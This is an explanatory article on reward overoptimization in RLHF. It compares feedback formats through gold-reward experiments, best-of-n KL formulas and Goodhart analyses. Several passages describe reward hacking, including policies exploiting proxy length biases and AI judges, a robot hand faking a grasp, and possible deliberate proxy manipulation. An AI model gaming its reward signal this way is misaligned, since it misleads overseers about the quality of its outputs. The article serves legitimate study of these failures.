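# Measuring reward overoptimization for each feedback format with gold-reward experiments

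## Feedback formats, proxy rewards and gold rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward behavior that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. People judge samples of a model's output, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments so that it can score new outputs. An optimizer then adjusts the first model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. The initial policy is the model before optimization. The reward model's score is a proxy reward because it approximates what people want, and it is the only signal that guides the policy during optimization.

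The approximation fails under enough optimization. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They optimized several policies to different degrees against one reward model and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people's actual preferences fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences. This is called overoptimization, meaning that proxy reward keeps rising while quality stagnates or falls. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is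 not quite the right target.

Most RLHF collects judgments as pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator picks the better of two outputs. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) regard this as a very limited channel and argue for more expressive ones. An experiment can separately measure whether a more expressive channel also yields a reward that withstands more optimization.

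### One judgment in seven formats

A feedback format is the form in which a judge reports on behavior. Suppose a news article says that a town council has voted five to four to close its swimming pool in March because repairs would cost £2 million, and a model writes two summaries of it.

Summary A: "The council narrowly voted to close the pool in March because of repair costs."

Summary B: "The council voted unanimously to close the pool in March. Repairs would have cost £2 million."

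The judge thinks A is better, because B gets the vote wrong. Here is that opinion in each format.

| Format | What the judge provides |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better than B. |
| Rating | For accuracy, A gets 7 out of 7 and B gets 4. |
| Demonstration | A summary of the judge's own: "The council voted 5–4 to close the pool in March, citing a £2 million repair bill." |
| Correction | Summary B with "unanimously" changed to "by five votes to four". |
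| Step label | Summary B, first sentence: wrong. Second sentence: right. |
| Critique | "B misreports the vote. It was five to four, and the narrow margin matters." |
| Rubric check | Summary B reports the decision: yes. Describes the vote correctly: no. Gives the reason: yes. |

The ratings follow the scoring guide that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their labelers. Under that guide, a summary that contradicts its source on a substantial point scores 4 for accuracy. Without such a guide, judges may give the same summary different scores.

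A policy needs one number per output as its reward, so it cannot train directly on any of these formats. Each format requires a different method to produce that number.

For comparisons the standard route is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

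Ratings are already numbers, so a reward model can learn to predict them. Lambert notes that developers more often reduce them to comparisons, which discards the size of the gap between ratings. A correction also becomes a comparison between the edited summary and the original. This pair is unusually informative because the two texts differ only where the judge saw a fault.

Developers usually use demonstrations without a reward, fine-tuning the model to make the demonstrated text more probable, as Stiennon and colleagues did to produce their initial policy. They can also derive a reward from a demonstration by treating it as the winner of a comparison with the model's own output, or by using inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behavior. Jeon and coauthors, whose account Metz and colleagues summarize, treat every piece of feedback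 as a choice from a set of options. The judge chooses between two summaries when comparing them, and from every summary they could have written when giving a demonstration.

A model trained on step labels estimates the probability that each step is correct. The experimenter must then choose how to combine these probabilities into one reward, and the same labels can give quite different rewards depending on that choice. If the two sentences of summary B get probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the reward is 0.5 using the mean and 0.1 using the minimum.

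Rubric checks need a similar decision about weights. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the positive part of the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. With weights of 3, 3 and 2 for the decision, the vote and the reason, summary B earns 5 points out of 8. Here the proxy reward comes from a judge model and a list of criteria, and there may be no purpose-trained reward model.

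Critiques are the feedback format least like a numerical reward. They are mainly used to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. The training set in *EnGRICH* (2026) has 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 also carry supervision derived from human critiques. Since the critiques supplement the comparisons, any benefit comes from the two together. More generally, an experiment on feedback formats also tests the method used to turn each format into a reward.

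### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the policy's outputs at many points during optimization, which is expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that the effects are small and many measurements are needed, so the number of labels becomes very large. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set of Stiennon and colleagues alone. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model.

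Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of the human. They treated its score, called the gold reward, as the truth. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) illustrates this procedure with an experiment.

1. Choose a gold reward that can score any output the policy might produce. Aouad and colleagues took a reward model with 70 billion parameters.
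2. Use it to label outputs in one format. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, arranged them in 300 pairs per prompt, and in the noiseless version marked whichever response had the higher gold reward as preferred. This makes 300,000 comparisons.
3. Train a proxy on the labels alone. Their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Labels kept out of training can serve to measure static accuracy, which is how often the proxy agrees with gold labels on a fixed test set before any optimization.
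4. Optimize the policy against the proxy by increasing amounts, without consulting the gold reward.
5. Score the policy's outputs at each stage with both rewards, and plot the two against the distance the policy has moved.

The gold curve usually rises, then flattens or falls, while the proxy curve keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold curve well. The two most important quantities in such a plot are the peak gold reward, which is the highest gold reward reached during the run, and the proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward at the same point. The gap is meaningful only after both rewards are on a common scale, because the zero of a reward model is arbitrary.

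To test another format, the experimenter changes the labels in step 2 and the training in step 3. This is easy for ratings and demonstrations, because a gold reward that gives each output one score can supply ratings as easily as comparisons, and the highest-scoring of many samples can serve as a demonstration. But one score is not enough to produce a critique or identify the faulty sentence. For those formats, the experimenter needs either a gold reward that scores parts of an output or a language model that writes text consistent with the score. The language model will make mistakes, which add label noise (differences between a label and what the gold reward implies).

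Replacing human labelers with a gold reward also removes part of the problem. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. The labels can also differ from what people intend, because labelers may choose an output that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. This second mismatch cannot occur with a gold reward, because its labels are correct by definition.

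The omission matters for comparing formats because people do not judge equally well in all of them. Even after careful training, the labelers of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. A gold-reward experiment will not show whether people find critiques easier or harder to get right than seven-point ratings. Gao and colleagues add that reward models tend to correlate with one another. A proxy may therefore match a gold model more closely than it would match a person's judgments.

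### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual measure of distance on the horizontal axis is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the optimized policy and the initial one. In words: draw outputs from the optimized policy, ask how much more probable each one is under that policy than under the initial policy, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average. In symbols, for a prompt x, an optimized policy π and an initial policy π₀,

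KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ], with outputs y drawn from π.

Experiments then average this divergence over prompts. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A divergence of zero means that the initial and optimized policies behave identically. If every output of the optimized policy is about 2.7 times as probable as it was under the initial policy, the divergence is 1 nat. The divergence is large when the optimized policy often produces text that the initial policy would almost never write.

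The simplest way to move a policy by a controlled amount is best-of-n: sample n outputs from the initial policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. No training is necessary, and the divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive the formula, we can rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws then has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winning outputs, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

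The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy is about 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples therefore adds only about four nats. One large batch of samples is enough to estimate the gold reward for every smaller n. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) draws 256 samples per prompt and sorts them by proxy reward from lowest to highest. The sample in position i has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n samples with probability C(i−1, n−1) / C(256, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is the sum of the samples' gold rewards weighted by these probabilities.

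Strictly, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* and show that the bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as is normally the case for long free text. In an extreme case where a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

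Ties in the proxy reward have a similar effect, especially in coarse formats. Suppose a tenth of the initial policy's summaries pass every check in a short rubric. Once best-of-n reliably finds one of those, increasing n adds no further selection, and the true divergence levels off at log 10, or 2.3 nats. A plot that relies on the formula would therefore show the rubric reward withstanding more optimization than was actually applied. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, so a fair comparison of formats uses the same optimizer throughout.

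### Why a richer format might help, and why it might not

To test whether a richer feedback format lets the policy be optimized further before gold reward falls, an experiment would change only the format and keep the gold reward, initial policy, optimizer and labeling budget fixed. No experiment found so far compares all the formats this way over the same range of KL divergence, but existing experiments each cover part of the comparison.

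We might expect richer feedback to reduce overoptimization because detail rules out wrong explanations for a preference. The label "A is better than B" doesn't show whether summary B lost because of the false vote, because it was longer, or because it contained a sum of money. Many comparisons should eliminate the accidental explanations, but with limited data some remain, and Aouad and colleagues think it natural that a proxy trained on little preference data is more susceptible to overoptimization. A critique that mentions the vote gives the reason in one label, so a richer format should act like a larger dataset. Stiennon and colleagues similarly suggested that demonstrations, edits and explanations could all help train more capable reward models.

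We can expect overoptimization even with more detailed feedback, because every learned signal has errors that optimization can exploit. Aouad and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Skalse and coauthors that a nontrivial proxy is safe from this kind of exploitation only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. More detail also means more parts that can be wrong. A rubric with ten criteria, for example, gives the policy ten separate judgments that it could satisfy in appearance only. Lambert warns that making a reward function more specific risks instability, because reinforcement learning becomes more likely to exploit it.

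Rubric rewards can be overoptimized despite their detail. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its peak gold score of 31.2% near step 240. Its gold score then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%, leaving the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240. The experiment had no matched run on comparisons, so it doesn't show whether comparisons would have failed sooner.

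Changing the feedback format can make reward hacking worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge assessed solutions to math problems, and the policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

I think the two expectations can both be right, since they concern different outputs.

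More detailed labels should make a proxy more accurate on summaries like those it trained on, but a policy exploits the proxy with summaries that only a heavily optimized policy would write. Accuracy on a fixed set of summaries is weak evidence of accuracy on those. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues preferred human-improved summaries to the originals 82.8% of the time, almost matching human evaluators at 84.1%. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. That length bias barely shows in the overall figure, and it is the sort of error that a policy learns to exploit under optimization. A richer format could remove the bias and raise the peak gold reward, but also introduce a new error that makes gold reward fall more steeply after the peak.

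## Pairwise comparisons: the original gold-reward experiment

Pairwise comparisons have the most complete overoptimization measurements of any feedback format, because Gao and colleagues designed the gold-reward experiment around them. They measured gold reward over a wide range of KL divergence, using two optimizers and many proxy model sizes and amounts of data. They tested no other format, so their results alone can't show how formats compare.

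The experiment grew out of work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Earlier in 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* had set out the mathematics of best-of-n and used KL divergence to measure the amount of optimization. If an optimizer draws outputs from the initial policy until one meets some condition, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that an output meets that condition. A divergence of 6.25 nats therefore corresponds to accepting about one output in 520.

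### The set-up

The main policy was a GPT-3 language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Its prompts were written instructions for many kinds of task. For the gold reward, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier instruction-following project. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, so the largest was half the size of the gold model. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance.

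Gao and colleagues used the policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompt, and always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the 100,000 comparisons from training to measure the proxies' loss. They had also tried sampling the labels, so that the response with the higher gold score was preferred most of the time but not always, but the results were noisier.

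They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy through many small updates. RLHF developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy close to its starting point, but Gao and colleagues set this penalty to zero in all but one experiment.

One of their examples shows best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold score was 0.48. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado full of debris highest, at 0.90, but the gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above "A sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. This doesn't count as a mistake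 in the experiment, because the gold reward defines the truth. Scores averaged over many prompts follow a much smoother curve.

### Two formulas and their peaks

For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fit their gold curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

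R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the formula to a measured curve. Roughly, α sets how steeply gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains why d is a natural variable. If extreme rewards are no more common among the initial policy's outputs than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) in reward, whatever algorithm produced it. With σ = 1, this limit is about 1.41d. An α of 1 in the best-of-n formula therefore means that the policy starts out gaining about 70% of the maximum possible, and the β term describes how its gain falls further below that maximum as d increases.

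The best-of-n peak follows from setting the slope of αd − βd² to zero. The slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats, and the peak gold reward is 1.25. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 1,400 samples. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that expression gives the peak's location.)

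For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd.

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8, where d = 4.5 and the KL is 20 nats. If β were 0.2, as in the best-of-n example, the peak would move to a KL of almost 3,000 nats. The same β has a different meaning in each formula, so coefficients are comparable only between curves fitted with the same formula.

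The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so the formula would exceed Mroueh's ceiling there, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably does not hold in that region. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but this predicted high-KL results substantially worse. Using a power of d instead required an extra constant, and the best-fitting exponent was so small that the power was nearly the same as the logarithm.

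Later evidence leaves the choice of formula more open. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries with those in the dataset, and used the win rate in place of gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula if it has no constant term, fitted about equally well.

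### Predicting the curve in advance

A formula with two constants can fit many curves that rise and then bend over, so it should also be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well.

This is a demanding test, as the illustrative numbers show. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward at n = 1,000 is 1.249, just short of the peak of 1.25. The measured data would contain no decline, so the decline would have to be extrapolated from the bend in the rising part. At n = 60,000 the formula gives 1.16, only 7% below the peak, so detecting the fall takes many prompts.

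The proxy's own scores were harder to fit. They appear to grow roughly linearly with d, but a straight line fitted poorly and underestimated them at higher KL. The formula can predict the peak gold reward, but the gap between proxy and gold scores is harder to predict.

### What α and β are taken to mean

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different ways that a proxy can fail. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus unrelated noise. An output with a very high proxy score probably has both a good gold score and a lucky error, so its gold score is lower than the proxy score suggests. If both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected gold score is

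gold = proxy × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, an output with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.5. Selecting harder still raises the gold reward, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

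Such noise never makes gold reward fall, so they attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. Optimization produces outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, and proxy reward is less closely related to gold reward on these outputs. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. A smaller β would then mean that the proxy tracks gold reward better on unfamiliar outputs.

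Some kinds of noise can make the true reward decline even without unfamiliar outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied errors that are independent of the true reward. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and the true reward has no upper limit, then optimizing harder can raise the true reward indefinitely. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, the outputs with the highest proxy scores mostly have very large errors, and their average true reward falls back toward that of the initial policy.

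Heavy tails don't seem to be the usual explanation. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a chat model with an open 7-billion-parameter reward model, the scores looked approximately normal. Independent errors cannot push the gold reward of best-of-n below its starting level, because selecting on the true reward plus an independent error never favors worse outputs. If a gold curve ends below its starting level, the proxy must have errors that favor worse outputs, such as a length bias.

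The idea that α and β correspond to different Goodhart effects remains an interpretation. When a reader objected online that these effects should not separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that part of the regressional effect can be separated out but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry." They also did not expect a policy to deliberately manipulate its proxy, because their models were too weak, and warned that the formulas may not hold for models capable of doing so.

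### What moves the curve

With 90,000 training comparisons and a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, larger proxies led to better gold scores. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as proxy size increased. Under the interpretation above, larger proxies helped in reinforcement learning because they were more robust to unfamiliar outputs, not because they were less noisy on familiar ones.

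More comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but α and β followed less regular trends. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693, and one pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684 and did not change the gold score, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and improved the gold score substantially. The proxies therefore needed more distinct labels rather than more training on the same ones. Larger proxies needed almost as many comparisons as smaller ones to start learning, although Gao and colleagues say that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to the set-up. An experiment that compares feedback formats with too few labels could find no difference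 between them because none of its proxies had learned anything.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. If this held across formats, a fixed test set would be enough to compare the formats. But Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relation, among policies of the same size, between how accurately a policy's implied reward classified preferences and how good its summaries were.

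Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started with better outputs and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty made training settle at a lower KL but did not measurably change the gold reward at any given KL, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. In the online discussion, Gao and colleagues said they were less confident in their KL penalty result than in their other results, because they had seen it depend on training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023)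 found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that a KL penalty alone could prevent overoptimization, but only if it was large enough to significantly reduce final performance.

### The coefficients as a signature of a format

To compare feedback formats using the two constants, an experimenter could train one proxy on comparisons and another on ratings, optimize the same initial policy against each, and fit α and β to the two gold curves. A format with a high α helps the policy choose among ordinary outputs, and one with a low β stays useful under heavy optimization. Neither constant alone determines which format is better. In a hypothetical example under best-of-n, format A has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and format B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.1.

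| KL (nats) | Gold reward, format A | Gold reward, format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Format A would look better in an experiment that stopped at 1 nat, but B would look better in one that went to 9 nats. The rows for 4 and 9 nats also show that format A can have the same gold reward on either side of its peak, so someone with only one measurement could mistake an overoptimized policy for an underoptimized one.

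Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach Format B's peak at 16 nats. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which reached at most 8.4 nats. A robust format may therefore peak beyond the range that best-of-n can measure, and researchers would have to estimate the peak's height from the fitted formula.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, but the KL at its peak is very sensitive to the fitted coefficients. Starting from α = 1 and β = 0.4, a 10% reduction in β raises it from 20 nats to 35. The same reduction in the best-of-n formula raises the KL at the peak by 23%. Small fitting errors could therefore look like large differences between formats, so reporting the measured gold curves with the coefficients would be safer.

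Other formats may also not follow either formula, since Gao and colleagues selected both using proxies trained on comparisons. A proxy with many tied scores, as a short rubric might give, could produce a curve that levels off with no peak. Fitting α and β to that curve would still return values, but they wouldn't describe it.

### What is specific to comparisons

Three choices in the original design depend on the feedback format. The first is the noiseless binary label. A response that beats another by 0.01 gets the same label as one that beats it by 3, so the labels preserve the gold model's ranking but not how far apart the scores are. Ratings from the same gold model would preserve both, and a difference between the two formats might reflect this extra information alone. Noiseless labels are also easier to learn from than real ones, so Coste and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons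 in some runs to imitate disagreement between people.

Gao and colleagues also had to recenter the rewards, because a proxy trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero point. They shifted every reward so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold reward to have a variance of one. A proxy trained on numerical ratings already has a zero point, and shifting its rewards would hide a real error if the proxy rated everything too highly.

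The remaining step is to recalibrate the proxies' scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins should have a much higher reward than its rival, even if their gold rewards are close. Training on noiseless labels therefore distorts the size of the reward differences. Gao and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the proxy's predicted probabilities best matched the gold model's on held-out pairs. A proxy trained on ratings would need a different correction, or perhaps none.

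Recentering and recalibration do not change the order of the scores, so best-of-n selects the same output and the gold curve and its coefficients stay the same. The proxy-gold gap does change, so comparing gaps across formats also means comparing two calibration methods.

### Reusing the design, and feedback over several rounds

Other researchers have rebuilt the experiment with models that anyone can download. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They observed no overoptimization under best-of-n when they scored each output by the lowest of its five proxy scores. How an experimenter uses the labels can therefore greatly affect overoptimization, even when the feedback format stays the same. Aouad and colleagues used a theoretical model to derive a law linking the number of comparisons to peak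 gold reward, and they tested it by reusing the design with a larger gold model.

All of these experiments collect the labels once, before optimization. Developers often repeat the process, gathering new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and training a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that α and β stay the same in each, and that distances and gains add up. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

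R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds of feedback therefore adds βd log k. The α term is unchanged, so under the paper's interpretation, fresh labels reduce extremal but not regressional Goodhart. The formula implies diminishing returns, since log k is 0.69 for two rounds, 1.10 for three and 1.39 for four.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million, and proxies with 70 million and 160 million. Each round used comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the proxy and gold curves were much closer together. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

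The diminishing returns agree with the prediction, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Gao and colleagues imagined dividing one optimization run into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 PPO steps in every round. Their most successful method also reset the policy to its initial state each round, so its distance from that state did not accumulate, and trained each new proxy on a growing set of all the comparisons so far. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from its earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

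Part of the benefit of pooling must come from having four times as many comparisons. But proxies trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did substantially better than the first proxy, with no more labels than it had. Labels on the current policy's outputs are evidently more useful than the same number of labels on the initial policy's outputs. A fair test of two formats would therefore have judges assess outputs from the same policies in both. Otherwise, one format could appear more robust only because its labels covered more optimized outputs.

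## Ratings and graded preferences against binary comparisons

A single gold reward can supply both ratings and comparisons, but researchers have compared the two formats mostly by static accuracy or benchmark scores. No study found so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, plots gold reward against KL divergence for each format. The closest study plots gold reward against training steps.

### Regression on scores, logistic loss on pairs

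A reward model usually learns from ratings by regression. Training minimizes the squared difference between the reward and the rating:

loss = (r(A) − rating of A)²

For comparisons, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred response wins:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a judge rates summary A at 7 and summary B at 4, and the proxy gives them 5 and 3. The squared-error regression loss is 4 + 1 = 5, and training pulls both scores up toward their ratings. The logistic loss for preferring A to B is only 0.13, because the proxy already puts A ahead by 2. Training still widens the gap, and no finite gap brings the loss to zero.

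Accurate enough scores guarantee correct comparisons, because a proxy that misjudges each of two responses by less than half the true gap between them must put them in the right order. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a related result for averages, that lowering the squared error also lowers an upper limit on pairwise errors. The reverse does not hold, since a proxy can order every pair correctly with scores that are far too high. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that if people only compare responses, there may be no true numerical reward beyond the order of the responses. This doubt does not arise in a gold-reward experiment, because the researchers choose the true rewards in advance.

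### What a grade adds to a comparison

Between a binary comparison and a pair of ratings lies the graded preference, such as "much better", "slightly better" or "tied". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, interpret each grade as the share z of people who would prefer A. Writing Δ for r(A) − r(B), their loss is

loss = −z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = z, so the grade sets a target for the gap: Δ = log(z / (1 − z)). They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer A, which gives a target of 1.1. A tie gives a target of zero. A binary label sets z to 1, which makes the target infinite.

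Other losses use the grade as a number m, with 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), demands a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), gives a stronger preference more weight, as if the pair appeared m times in the data. For a pair that annotators marked "much better", the losses are:

| Gap in the proxy's scores | Binary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
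|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in the right direction | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 3, in the wrong direction | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The scaled loss penalizes the serious mistake most, while the margin loss also heavily penalizes a correct ranking with a small reward gap. Both losses need a number for each grade. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the grades equally by default, although annotators may not see the steps as equal.

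### Finer labels from one gold model

Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels help when data are limited. Their proof assumes that the average label equals the true share of people who prefer A, whatever scale the annotators use. If that share is 80%, then 80% of binary labels are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a variance of 0.16. A three-level scale can reach the same average with 60% wins and 40% ties, which lowers the variance to 0.06. If the scale includes 0.8, every label can be 0.8, and the variance is zero.

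With unlimited data, every such scale leads to the same reward model. With limited data, a finer scale has a lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the reward model could fit random noise. The lower complexity reduces the theoretical upper limit on errors with new data, but doesn't guarantee fewer errors in a given experiment.

To test the idea, they had a 27-billion-parameter reward model relabel an existing preference dataset in four ways. The "oracle" labels were the model's exact probabilities, and the other three sets were random draws from five, three or two levels with the same average. They trained two small models on each version, five times each. They measured in-distribution accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and out-of-distribution accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

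| Labels | Llama 1B, in | Llama 1B, out | Gemma 2B, in | Gemma 2B, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| 5-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| 3-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

In distribution, the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Out of distribution, a third level adds about 3.5 points, and two more levels add less than one. This gain suggests that graded labels might reduce overoptimization, which also takes a proxy beyond its training data. But RewardBench pairs are not outputs that a policy has optimized against the proxy. The binary labels were noisier as well as coarser, because random draws gave some pairs the wrong winner. The experiment did not test the noiseless binary labels that Gao and colleagues used.

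In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the total at 32,768 pairs and replaced some of the untied pairs with ties. With 25% ties, in-distribution accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. Out-of-distribution results were mixed. With 75% ties, Llama gained about a point and Gemma lost about one. Training only on ties failed completely, since a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

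Ties changed the size of the reward gaps much more than their order. Gemma's cross-entropy against the oracle probabilities, which heavily penalizes overconfident predictions, fell from 6.5 with no ties to 0.6 with 25% ties. This can matter in reinforcement learning because the scale of the reward affects training.

### Ratings and preferences on the same responses

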